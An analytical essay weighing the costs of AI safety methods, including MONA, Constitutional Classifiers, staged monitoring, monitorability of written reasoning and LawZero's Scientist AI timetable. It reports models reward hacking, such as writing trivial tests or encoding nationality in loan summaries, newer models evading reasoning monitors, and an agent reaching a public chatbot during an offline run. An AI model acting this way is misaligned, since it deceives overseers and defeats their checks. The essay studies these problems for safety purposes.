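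That degree of understanding is impressive but extremely expensive. Gao and colleagues say sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At 100 times the cost, the frontier model in the earlier example would take $100 billion to train and would have to bring in $20 per request.

Some of this computation may be avoidable. Many units stop contributing anything during training, and the program calculates updates even for weights that it then sets to zero. The researchers see considerable room for improvement, but they think fundamental constraints will keep such networks from approaching the efficiency of ordinary ones. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

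The researchers see more promise in using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They could train a series of readable models, up to about GPT-3's level of ability, and look for the same circuits in larger systems. Or they could train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two, and cover only a narrow subject such as deception. This second approach would leave the ordinary model's ability intact and make the sparse model a separate research expense.

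*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in a sparse model could be explained one at a time, which wasn't true of an ordinary model. This doesn't reduce the cost of training, though, and people still have to interpret the model before it can be considered safe. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand.

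### Limiting how far ahead RL looks

RL can teach a model to score well on the training measure without doing what its developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers usually penalise the behaviour once they notice it, but this fails if the model finds a plan that people can't recognise as bad. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that removes the reward for such plans without anyone having to detect them.

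Ordinary RL gives an action credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow from it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, counts only the immediate reward and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task:

ordinary RL: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer, who must judge before seeing the outcome.

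The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model. The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code, and earned a reward if the code passed those tests. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write correct tests so easy that almost any code would pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they made the next step easier. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

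Measuring the tax by training reward would misleadingly suggest that MONA made the model worse, as the second experiment shows even more clearly. The model summarised loan applications, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to hide the nationality in its choice of words, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, so its whole apparent loss came from not cheating.

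These experiments don't show that MONA would improve a commercial model. The researchers had instructed the programming model to write bad code so that RL had room to improve it, and each task had only two steps. They also chose tasks in which reward hacking would earn a higher reward. If a task had a perfect measure of success, ordinary RL should do at least as well as MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce capability in some cases. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved of the move in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. They developed MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and they don't recommend it for today's systems, whose reward hacking developers can probably still catch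 and correct.

The approvals could also become expensive, although MONA needed no extra supervision in the experiments because both methods used the same feedback. An agent that practises a million tasks of 100 steps each would need 100 million approvals. These would cost $1 million if another model approved each step for a cent, or $100 million if people did it for a dollar a step.

Of these methods, MONA comes closest to Bengio's consequence invariance, and one further experiment supports his strictness by showing that a small exception for real outcomes was enough to undo the protection. The researchers based the approval on what actually happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. Reward hacking came back because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy.

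### Adjustments and redesigns

The table lists the measured losses in capability. Numbers in different rows come from different tests, so they aren't comparable.

| Method | Change in capability | Change in compute | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals, Huang and colleagues | Reasoning average fell from 63.4 to 32.5 | 10 minutes on eight chips | 32 billion parameters |
| Refusals with long reasoning, Huang and colleagues | Reasoning average fell from 63.4 to 56.3 | 15 minutes on eight chips | 32 billion parameters |
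| Filtering biology, O'Brien and colleagues | General average went from 56.1 to between 55.5 and 57.9 | At most 0.83% more training | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Filtering weapons data, Chen and colleagues | No significant drop, mathematics noisy | Not reported | "Medium", no figure given |
| Weight sparsity, Gao and colleagues | None, because the comparison holds ability fixed | 100 to 1,000 times more, in training and use | At most tens of millions of nonzero weights |
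| MONA, Farquhar and colleagues | Lower training reward, better code on separate tests | Same feedback, compute not reported | Gemini 1.5 Flash, size not disclosed |

Fine-tuning and filtering keep the network's design and nearly all of its training, and they add very little computing. Weight sparsity changes the design and multiplies the computing needed for every calculation the network makes. MONA redesigns only the RL stage, and in its small experiments it needed no extra computing.

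Capability doesn't follow the same pattern, since the largest loss in the table came from ten minutes of fine-tuning and MONA produced better code than the standard method. The loss seems to depend more on whether a method interferes with something the tasks require. Few tasks require the facts that a biology filter removes, but all three of Huang's tests require written reasoning, which the short refusals disrupted. MONA stops a model from learning from the distant consequences of its actions, which matters little in a two-step task but could matter a lot in one with hundreds of steps.

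By this reasoning, the enormous penalty from weight sparsity doesn't predict how Scientist AI would perform, because Scientist AI would use ordinary dense networks. MONA is a better guide to how much capability it might lose, though Scientist AI would lose more because it uses no RL. The version that Bengio would make by fine-tuning an existing model is an adjustment. Huang's result suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow set of honest answers could damage that model's reasoning, as short refusals did, unless LawZero mixes in enough ordinary training data.

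A failed adjustment is also easier to recover from than a failed redesign, an advantage the table doesn't show. A developer whose refusal data ruins a model can discard the result and try a different mixture the same afternoon, while each serious attempt at a redesign requires training a network from scratch. Some of the extra cost of a new design comes from inexperience and should shrink with practice, but nobody can tell from a first result how much.

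### From small models to the frontier

O'Brien's experiment couldn't have shown whether filtering damages skills that appear only in much stronger models, such as designing a new drug. The unfiltered model was small and scored 45% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the researchers say they didn't train it to compete with the best models of its size.

The safety gain may also shrink with scale. A more capable model could work out some of the missing biology from the chemistry and medicine it did learn, or make better use of a paper it is given. O'Brien has since warned that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. To keep the same protection, a developer might have to remove increasing amounts of neighbouring science, and Chen and colleagues saw capability losses begin when that kind of material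 was removed.

The capability lost to MONA could be hard to see in small models for a different reason. The loss arises when an agent could have found a plan better than any its overseer understands, and Gemini 1.5 Flash wasn't going to find one for simple Python problems. The more an agent surpasses its overseer, the more such plans it has to give up. So the loss might be close to zero in every experiment researchers can run now and become large in the systems MONA is meant for.

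The evidence on weight sparsity is mixed. Larger models offered a better combination of readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Frontier models may also do complicated things in ways that have no simple description, however few connections they have.

Another problem is that, apart from MONA's short tasks, these studies measured capability with questions or passages that a model completes in one go, while frontier developers increasingly sell agents that work through long tasks. If safety training lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, which most of these tests would miss, its chance of completing a 200-step task without a mistake falls from 37% to 13%.

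## What monitors and readable reasoning add to running costs

A developer who doesn't want safety training to damage a model can instead check the model's requests, answers and actions while it runs. This is usually the cheapest safety measure to adopt. The developer keeps its existing model, can adjust the check quickly, and can switch it off if it causes trouble. Answers that pass the check are as good as they would have been without it.

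But the check takes extra compute on every request, can delay answers, and blocks some legitimate requests.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has measured these costs on its own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, which are language models trained to score text for harm. The classifiers guarded Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical weapons.

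The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It allows high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers translated and rephrased them for variety. They used these examples to fine-tune two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. One classifier reads the request, and the other reads the answer as Sonnet writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can therefore read the answer as Sonnet writes it, without waiting for a check of the whole answer.

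The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. They cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%.

Refusal rates depend heavily on how strict and how broad the check is. An earlier prototype, which the researchers made as strict as they could for a public test, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved method refused about 1.7% when its constitution also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. A guardrail like LawZero's, meant to handle any harm people can describe, would have a much wider scope.

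### The cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for monitoring by reusing calculations the main model already makes. As a model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. A linear probe computes a harm score as a weighted sum of these numbers, using learned weights. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while the model takes about 54 billion.

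The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and answer together. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a false alarm.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, one of the company's larger models. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the Haiku classifier costs the same to run whichever model it monitors. If the main model cost a fifth as much, the same checks would add about 5%.

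In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that comparison is across different models and traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third.

The cheaper system seems to protect at least as well as the older one. People paid to attack it made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. At the older design's failure rate, they would have found about four. The difference could be luck, but if the savings had badly weakened the check, the attackers would probably have found more.

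A model that refuses only 0.05% of requests still refuses 5 million if it receives 10 billion in its lifetime, as in the earlier example. If a check wrongly stops an agent on 0.05% of its steps, and these errors are independent, it interrupts about 10% of 200-step tasks. At an error rate of 0.38%, it interrupts 53%.

### The arithmetic of checking in stages

The successor is cheap mainly because the expensive classifier sees so little of the traffic. The added compute is

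cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the full check.

If the first check uses 1% of the main model's compute and passes 5% of cases to a checker as large as the main model, monitoring adds 1% + 5% × 100%, or 6%, to the main model's compute. Checking everything with the large checker would add 100%. The table shows how the total changes with the share of cases passed on and when the first check uses more compute.

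| Share passed to a full-size checker | Added compute if the first check costs 1% | Added compute if the first check costs 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 34% |
| 5% | 6% | 38% |
| 10% | 11% | 43% |
| 25% | 26% | 58% |
| 50% | 51% | 83% |
| 100% | 101% | 133% |

The cheaper the first check, the larger the share of the cost that comes from the cases it passes on, so passing on fewer cases saves little when the first check is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues had this problem with an earlier version of their system. Its first classifier cost about a third as much as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the first accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing it with the almost free probe, which passed on 5.5%, should have cut the total from about 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic to 5.5%. That is a nearly eightfold saving, consistent with the roughly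 eightfold saving they report.

The share of traffic sent to the full-size checker also limits how many dangerous cases the system can catch, because that checker reviews nothing else. Suppose a lightweight first check sends on 5% of traffic, and that 5% contains 90% of the dangerous cases. The system then misses the other 10%, even if the full-size checker makes no mistakes. Sending on 20% of traffic might capture 99% of the dangerous cases, but it would raise the added compute from 6% to 21%.

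Using a second copy of a model as a monitor can add less than 100% to the cost of a request, because models are cheaper to run when reading text than when writing it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the larger model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a 200-token request with a 2,000-token answer costs about 8.2 cents. A second copy that reads the whole exchange and gives a one-word verdict adds about 1.8 cents, or 22%. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the verdict, it adds about 120%.

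### Checking agents

Agents are expensive to monitor because the record of their work keeps growing. If an agent takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each, a checker that rereads the whole record at every step reads about 5 million tokens. At the prices above, that costs about $40, compared with $4 for the agent's own writing. The checker can avoid most of this cost by saving its earlier calculations. OpenAI charges 40 cents per million tokens for text a model has already processed, which brings the cost of checking the whole task to a little under $3.

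OpenAI now monitors all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Anthropic's 1% figure is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring agents, because its classifiers look for a few forbidden subjects, while a monitor for an agent may have to work out whether deleting a file was part of its task.

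Delay is also a bigger problem for agents. If a checker takes three seconds to approve each action, a 100-step task takes five minutes longer. If only the 5% of actions that look suspicious have to wait for approval, the delay falls to about 15 seconds. OpenAI warned that extra checks on Astra's cybersecurity work "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to the Reuters article *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026).

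A developer can avoid the delay by letting the agent continue while the monitor reads, but then harm may happen before anyone intervenes. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a training run in September 2026 in which an agent that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. A faster monitor would have stopped the run at most 15 minutes sooner. A person, or a program with the authority to stop the run, has to respond to the alerts, which also costs money.

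### Who should do the checking

Anthropic uses classifiers to look for people misusing a model. Bengio is more concerned with catching a model that misbehaves on its own. He distrusts small monitors for this because a smart agent can fool them, and full-size ones because they may be dishonest themselves, like the corruptible prison guard he compared them to when speaking to 80,000 Hours.

Wiblin interpreted the documentation for Mythos, an Anthropic model, to mean that the company had tried other monitors but chose Mythos to monitor itself because it was smarter than the others. He saw a contradiction in this, since a company that doesn't trust a model to act unmonitored has little reason to trust it as a monitor.

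The evidence on small monitors partly supports Bengio. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Combining different kinds of monitor can also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and small external classifier were more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, at a lower cost.

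Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they share the same blind spots. This supports Wiblin's suggestion that even a much less intelligent Scientist AI would be useful as an independent judge, since it would learn in a different way from the agent. However, Anthropic's tests involved people attacking a model, so they don't show whether a copy of a model would cover for it, which is Bengio's main reason for wanting a different kind of monitor.

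### The price of an honest guardrail

Bengio accepted Wiblin's estimate that an equally capable second model would roughly double the compute bill, but he pointed out that a current full-size monitor also doubles it.

Wiblin's estimate covers the cost of building the models, while Bengio's comparison applies only to the cost of running them. A company that uses a copy of its own model as the monitor pays nothing extra for training, but an honest guardrail of equal ability needs its own full training run. The table applies this difference to the earlier example, in which training and serving each cost 10 cents per request. In the staged checks, the first check costs 1% and sends 5% of cases to the next stage.

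| Monitor | Break-even price per request |
|---|---|
| None | 20 cents |
| Copy of the main model, checking everything | 30 cents |
| Copy of the main model, staged | 20.6 cents |
| Separate honest guardrail, checking everything | 40 cents |
| Separate honest guardrail, staged | 30.6 cents |
| Honest guardrail at a tenth of the cost, staged | 21.2 cents |

The estimate that a guardrail doubles costs is right if the guardrail is as large as the main model and checks everything. Staging the checks removes most of the guardrail's running cost but not the cost of training it, which companies could share. If five companies with similar models split the cost of one full-size guardrail, each would break even at 22.6 cents, 13% above the price with no monitor. Bengio hopes a smaller guardrail will be enough, which would save even more if he is right that predicting harm takes less ability than causing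 it.

Bengio's objection to small monitors also applies to staging. The honest guardrail reviews only the actions that the low-compute first check sends it, so an agent that can fool the first check avoids the guardrail. Sending the guardrail an extra 1% of actions at random would add about one percentage point to the compute. This would rarely catch any given harmful act, but if an agent committed 200, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

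### The monitorability tax

A monitor has more evidence to check when an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. Researchers define monitorability as how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Companies already pay for this reasoning because it improves the answers, so reading it adds only the cost of the monitor, though keeping the reasoning informative may add further costs.

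In December 2025, OpenAI described how a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one in capability while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more compute, and the extra running cost is called the monitorability tax. It is probably easier to monitor because it has to write out more of its reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters solves a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and one with 250 billion parameters needs 6,000. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the smaller model uses 50% more compute. In the example above, serving a request would cost 15 cents instead of 10. If the smaller model needed only 4,000 tokens, it would add no compute cost. The customer might still wait longer, because a model writes its tokens one after another. On the hardest tasks, there may be no smaller model that can match the larger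 one, even with more reasoning tokens.

Competition pushes developers towards shorter reasoning. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra as giving better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer on its own test of professional work. Some of the tokens removed may have been padding that was of no use to monitors. But a developer that pays for extra reasoning to help its monitors will look more expensive than one that doesn't.

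More efficient designs could raise the tax further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's reported use of looped transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly and so can reason more without writing it down. The experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If such a design saved 30% of the compute, a company that refused to use it would need about 43% more than rivals that used it.

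### Astra became harder to monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". So shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the drop, and paying for longer reasoning might not reverse it.

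Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags because its monitors miss more. Bensinger reported that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, though it is getting better at doing so.

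The trend seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety documents, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Thezvi expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, but thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

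After the first Astra results, OpenAI said it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Checking a model's internal activations can cost almost nothing, as Anthropic's probe shows. The researchers could train that probe on thousands of clear examples of dangerous chemistry, but clear examples of a model hiding its intentions are much harder to get.

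## Whether a safer alternative could arrive in time

If frontier models keep getting harder to monitor, an AI that is honest by design becomes more valuable, but people will also need it sooner. The critics Wiblin describes think Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Their argument needs three premises:

- The frontier keeps advancing quickly.
- Matching it takes money and engineering that safer projects lack.
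- Something irreversible happens before a safer project catches up.

All three have to be true. If AI progress stalled, even a slow project could catch up. If a government or a large company paid for the work, money would no longer be the obstacle. And if nothing irreversible happened in the meantime, a safer system that arrived ten years late could still replace the dangerous ones.

The irreversible event could be AI escaping human control, or a small group using AI to take power and keep it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now considers the power grab probably more likely, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. Making an AI an honest predictor wouldn't stop people from misusing it, so the relevant deadline for Scientist AI is the loss of control. Nobody knows when that would happen, but it's possible to estimate how far behind a safer project would be.

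### Turning cost into delay

Suppose a safer system needs *k* times as much effective compute as its rival to reach the same ability. Effective compute counts both the amount of calculation and how well the training method uses it, so a method that gets the same result from half the calculation doubles it. If a fixed budget buys *g* times as much effective compute each year, then after *t* years it buys *g* multiplied by itself *t* times. The safer project can match its rival's model once that figure reaches *k*, which gives

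delay in years = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

plus any late start. (Here ln is the natural logarithm.)

If *g* is 5, a system that needs twice the compute is 0.43 years (about five months) behind. One that needs 100 times the compute, the low end of the penalty for weight-sparse networks, is almost three years behind. The overhead is 50 times larger but the delay is less than seven times longer, because what the budget can buy is multiplied by *g* each year.

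A smaller budget has the same effect as a compute overhead. A project with a tenth of its rival's money and a design that needs twice the compute is as far behind as one with equal money and a design that needs 20 times the compute. At *g* = 5, that lag is almost two years.

The formula assumes that a developer can increase ability by adding compute. It leaves out the time researchers need to find missing ideas, debug their code and run tests that must be done in sequence. It also assumes that the safer design benefits from every improvement in training methods, and that its overhead stays the same as models grow. If developers reduced the overhead from 10 to 2 with practice, the delay at *g* = 5 would fall from 17 months to 5. The formula covers only training, not the cost of running the system. A safer system that costs twice as much to run could catch up in ability and still lose customers.

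### What a fixed budget buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6. If a safer system needs twice the compute, this uncertainty hardly changes the delay, which is six months at fourfold annual growth and a little under five months at sixfold.

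But a growth rate of 5 partly reflects increased spending by companies. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these roughly account for the growth in compute. A project with a fixed budget gets only the 49%, plus whatever it gains from better training methods. For such a project to reach a *g* of 5, those methods would have to become about 3.4 times as efficient every year.

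| Overhead | Better chips only (*g* = 1.49) | Methods also twice as efficient each year (*g* = 3) | Methods 3.4 times as efficient (*g* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07, one estimate for rewriting the text | 2 months | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 21 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6, roughly four explanations per record | 4.5 years | 20 months | 13 months |
| 100, the low end for weight sparsity | 11.5 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

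If Scientist AI works as intended, its training overhead is probably in the range covered by the first three rows. The delay due to compute would then be a few weeks to about a year and a half, as long as training methods keep improving.

How fast methods improve is hard to measure, because researchers have to compare models that differ in many ways. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives some idea. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 a year later, with only about a quarter more training compute. Better methods must account for much of the gain. But V3.2 also reasons at length before it answers, which takes extra compute during use, so the gain can't be converted directly into a value for *g*.

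### How fast the frontier moves

The highest score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a measure closer to useful work. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Delay looks worse on this measure. If that length doubles every six months, a system one year behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as its rival can, and if it doubles every four months, only an eighth as long.

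Growth in training compute may soon slow. The length of training runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, though it could be any time from 2025 to 2029. Training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips at once.

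The leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of it, their growth will depend on how fast chipmakers can expand. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training compute. Epoch AI nevertheless describes current trends on its dashboard as likely to continue through 2030.

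### A gap that widens

The delay formula gives the time a project needs to match the model its rival has today, but by then the rival will have a better one. The safer project stays a constant distance behind if both budgets grow at the same rate, and falls further behind if only the rival's budget grows.

Suppose better chips and methods together triple the effective compute each dollar buys every year, and frontier spending grows 3.5 times a year. The frontier's effective compute then grows 10.5 times a year, while that of a project on a fixed budget grows 3 times. In twelve months the project advances as far as the frontier does in about five and a half, so it falls more than six months further behind every year. If it starts with a budget equal to the frontier's and an overhead of 2, it is about three and a half months behind at first and nearly two years behind after three years. On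 the same assumptions, a hundredfold overhead would put a project about two years behind, and three years without a budget increase would delay it almost as much.

An earlier estimate put the computing for a frontier-scale training run at $830 million. If costs keep rising 3.5 times a year, a frontier run in two and a half years will cost about $19 billion. But if each dollar buys three times as much every year, matching today's model by then would cost only about $53 million, or a little over $100 million if the safer model needed twice the computing. A nonprofit with LawZero's government backing could plausibly pay for that. It could therefore build an honest version of today's frontier model, but would probably be more than two years behind the frontier by the time it did.

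### What open-weight models show

Developers of open-weight models already follow the frontier, often with less money. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, its analysts took the open model with the highest ECI score so far and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better.

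The word "significantly" makes the gap look smaller, because the average lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average gap in score was 8 points, and frontier models currently improve by that much in about seven months. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months, so open models may be falling slightly further behind.

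The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, with older Claude models on cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched a model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer tasks. This gap is smaller than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured before, but the results suggest that followers lag most on the long tasks that agents do.

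These results weaken the claim that only the richest companies can keep up. In Epoch's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. DeepSeek-R1 used about an eighth of the estimated training compute.

Scientist AI would have a harder time, though, because these developers follow a method that already works. They know what to aim for and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. They can also fine-tune on a stronger model's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1's worked solutions. The Predictor could train on those answers too, but only as records of another model's output, so it couldn't simply learn to imitate them.

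The published lag may also be smaller than the real one. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. A well-funded newcomer with a proven design could therefore hope for a lag of about four months at best. A project with an unproven design should expect a longer one. If Bengio is right that Scientist AI would reason better, it might eventually overtake the frontier, which copying alone can't do, but the first version would take just as long to finish.

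### LawZero's timetable

In January, Goldman reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* (2026) that Bengio was increasingly confident of finishing a safer alternative in "a reasonable number of years", before misaligned systems became powerful enough to do terrible damage.

In April he told 80,000 Hours that LawZero would first publish its theory and the program that prepares the data. He said a small guardrail, or one made by fine-tuning an open-weight model, could follow quickly if LawZero hired enough people. He called the agent the most ambitious part and said it "might take more years than months". LawZero published the theory in July.

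By November he was more worried, and said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he now thinks things could go wrong earlier than he had expected. He mentioned the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. LawZero has therefore shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect sooner. It wants to show that AI can be trained in a different way that doesn't lead almost systematically to reward hacking.

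Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from the same month, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Everyday use by companies could still come much later, and LawZero doesn't appear to have given a date for the agent.

A full-scale model would take longer even if everything went well. Suppose LawZero has a convincing demonstration at the end of 2027, then spends six months raising billions of dollars, a year on test runs, nine months on the main training run and three months on evaluation. The model would be ready in mid-2030. Doubling the compute would add perhaps five to eight months, much less than the two and a half years already in the schedule.

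LawZero might be able to rent chips instead of building a data centre, which takes about two years at the largest scale. Spread over nine months, the $830 million training run would need about 64,000 chips, around 4% of the capacity of the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of. LawZero may find it harder to persuade someone to rent it that many chips than to find them. A company that already had the chips and engineers could skip the fundraising and save at least six months.

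### Help from an unfinished system

Bengio's plan can start before the agent is finished. He argues that adding an early guardrail to companies' existing monitors will reduce the risk somewhat and leave more time to build the full system.

If frontier agents carried a 4% risk of catastrophe each year and a guardrail halved it, the total risk over five years would fall from about 18% to just under 10%. The risk would take ten years, instead of five, to reach 18%. Even an incomplete system could therefore provide a lot of extra time, but only if the guardrail keeps working as the agents improve. A guardrail two years behind the agents it monitors might catch clumsy misbehaviour but miss the most dangerous plans, so LawZero would have to keep updating it.

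Fine-tuning shortens the delay more directly. If LawZero started from the best open-weight model and spent three months fine-tuning and testing it, the result would be roughly seven to nine months behind the frontier. A frontier company could do the same with its own model and lose only the three months. It would have to repeat the work for every new model, but the delay wouldn't grow. This seems the strongest answer to the critics, because it avoids the fundraising and the second training run. But fine-tuning gives up the formal guarantee, so its value depends on experiments that LawZero hasn't yet published.

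Improving today's methods is faster still. Wiblin suggested that patching the worst problems might lower the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, which would prevent four times as much expected harm as going from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that people should do both, since developing a safe alternative would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. He thinks that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try, even with no assurance of finishing in time. He is probably right, and that is a reason to fund the project, but it doesn't make the project any more likely to be ready in time.

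### Which improvements carry over

If Scientist AI can reuse the frontier companies' own research, as Bengio expects, their spending partly funds the safer project too. Reuse works well for chips, architectures and pretraining, but much less well for reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI gives up and which developers use heavily to train reasoning models. Reasoning models are behind the recent acceleration on the ECI. If the Predictor improved at only the older rate of 6 points a year while the frontier gained 14, it would fall 8 points further behind every year, as much as the whole gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

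The real loss would probably be smaller. Some of the gain from reasoning models comes from using more compute on each answer, and the Explainer could do that too. Records from RL-trained agents would also help, after a delay. But the loss is still a serious problem for the argument that Scientist AI can keep pace by borrowing improvements, since the ones it can't copy directly may matter most.

### When AI does the research

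AI systems could also speed up work on safer AI. They can write training code, run experiments, search for errors in proofs and prepare data, as LawZero plans.

AI that speeds up research on safer designs would speed up frontier research as well. Suppose a safer design needs 24 more months of research, and dangerous AI is 36 months away. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, the design is ready in 8 months and dangerous AI arrives in 12, so the safer project's lead shrinks from 12 months to 4. Training runs, fundraising and legislation don't become three times as fast just because research does. A project that also needed nine months to train its model would have finished in time without the speedup, but with it would finish five months too late.

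If AI triples the speed of frontier research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the safer design takes 16 months and arrives four months late. There are reasons to expect such an imbalance. An AI agent can see immediately whether a change raised a benchmark score, but nobody has an equally reliable score for whether a model is honest. Frontier companies also own more of the compute needed to run AI researchers, and they can try new models internally before anyone else gets them.

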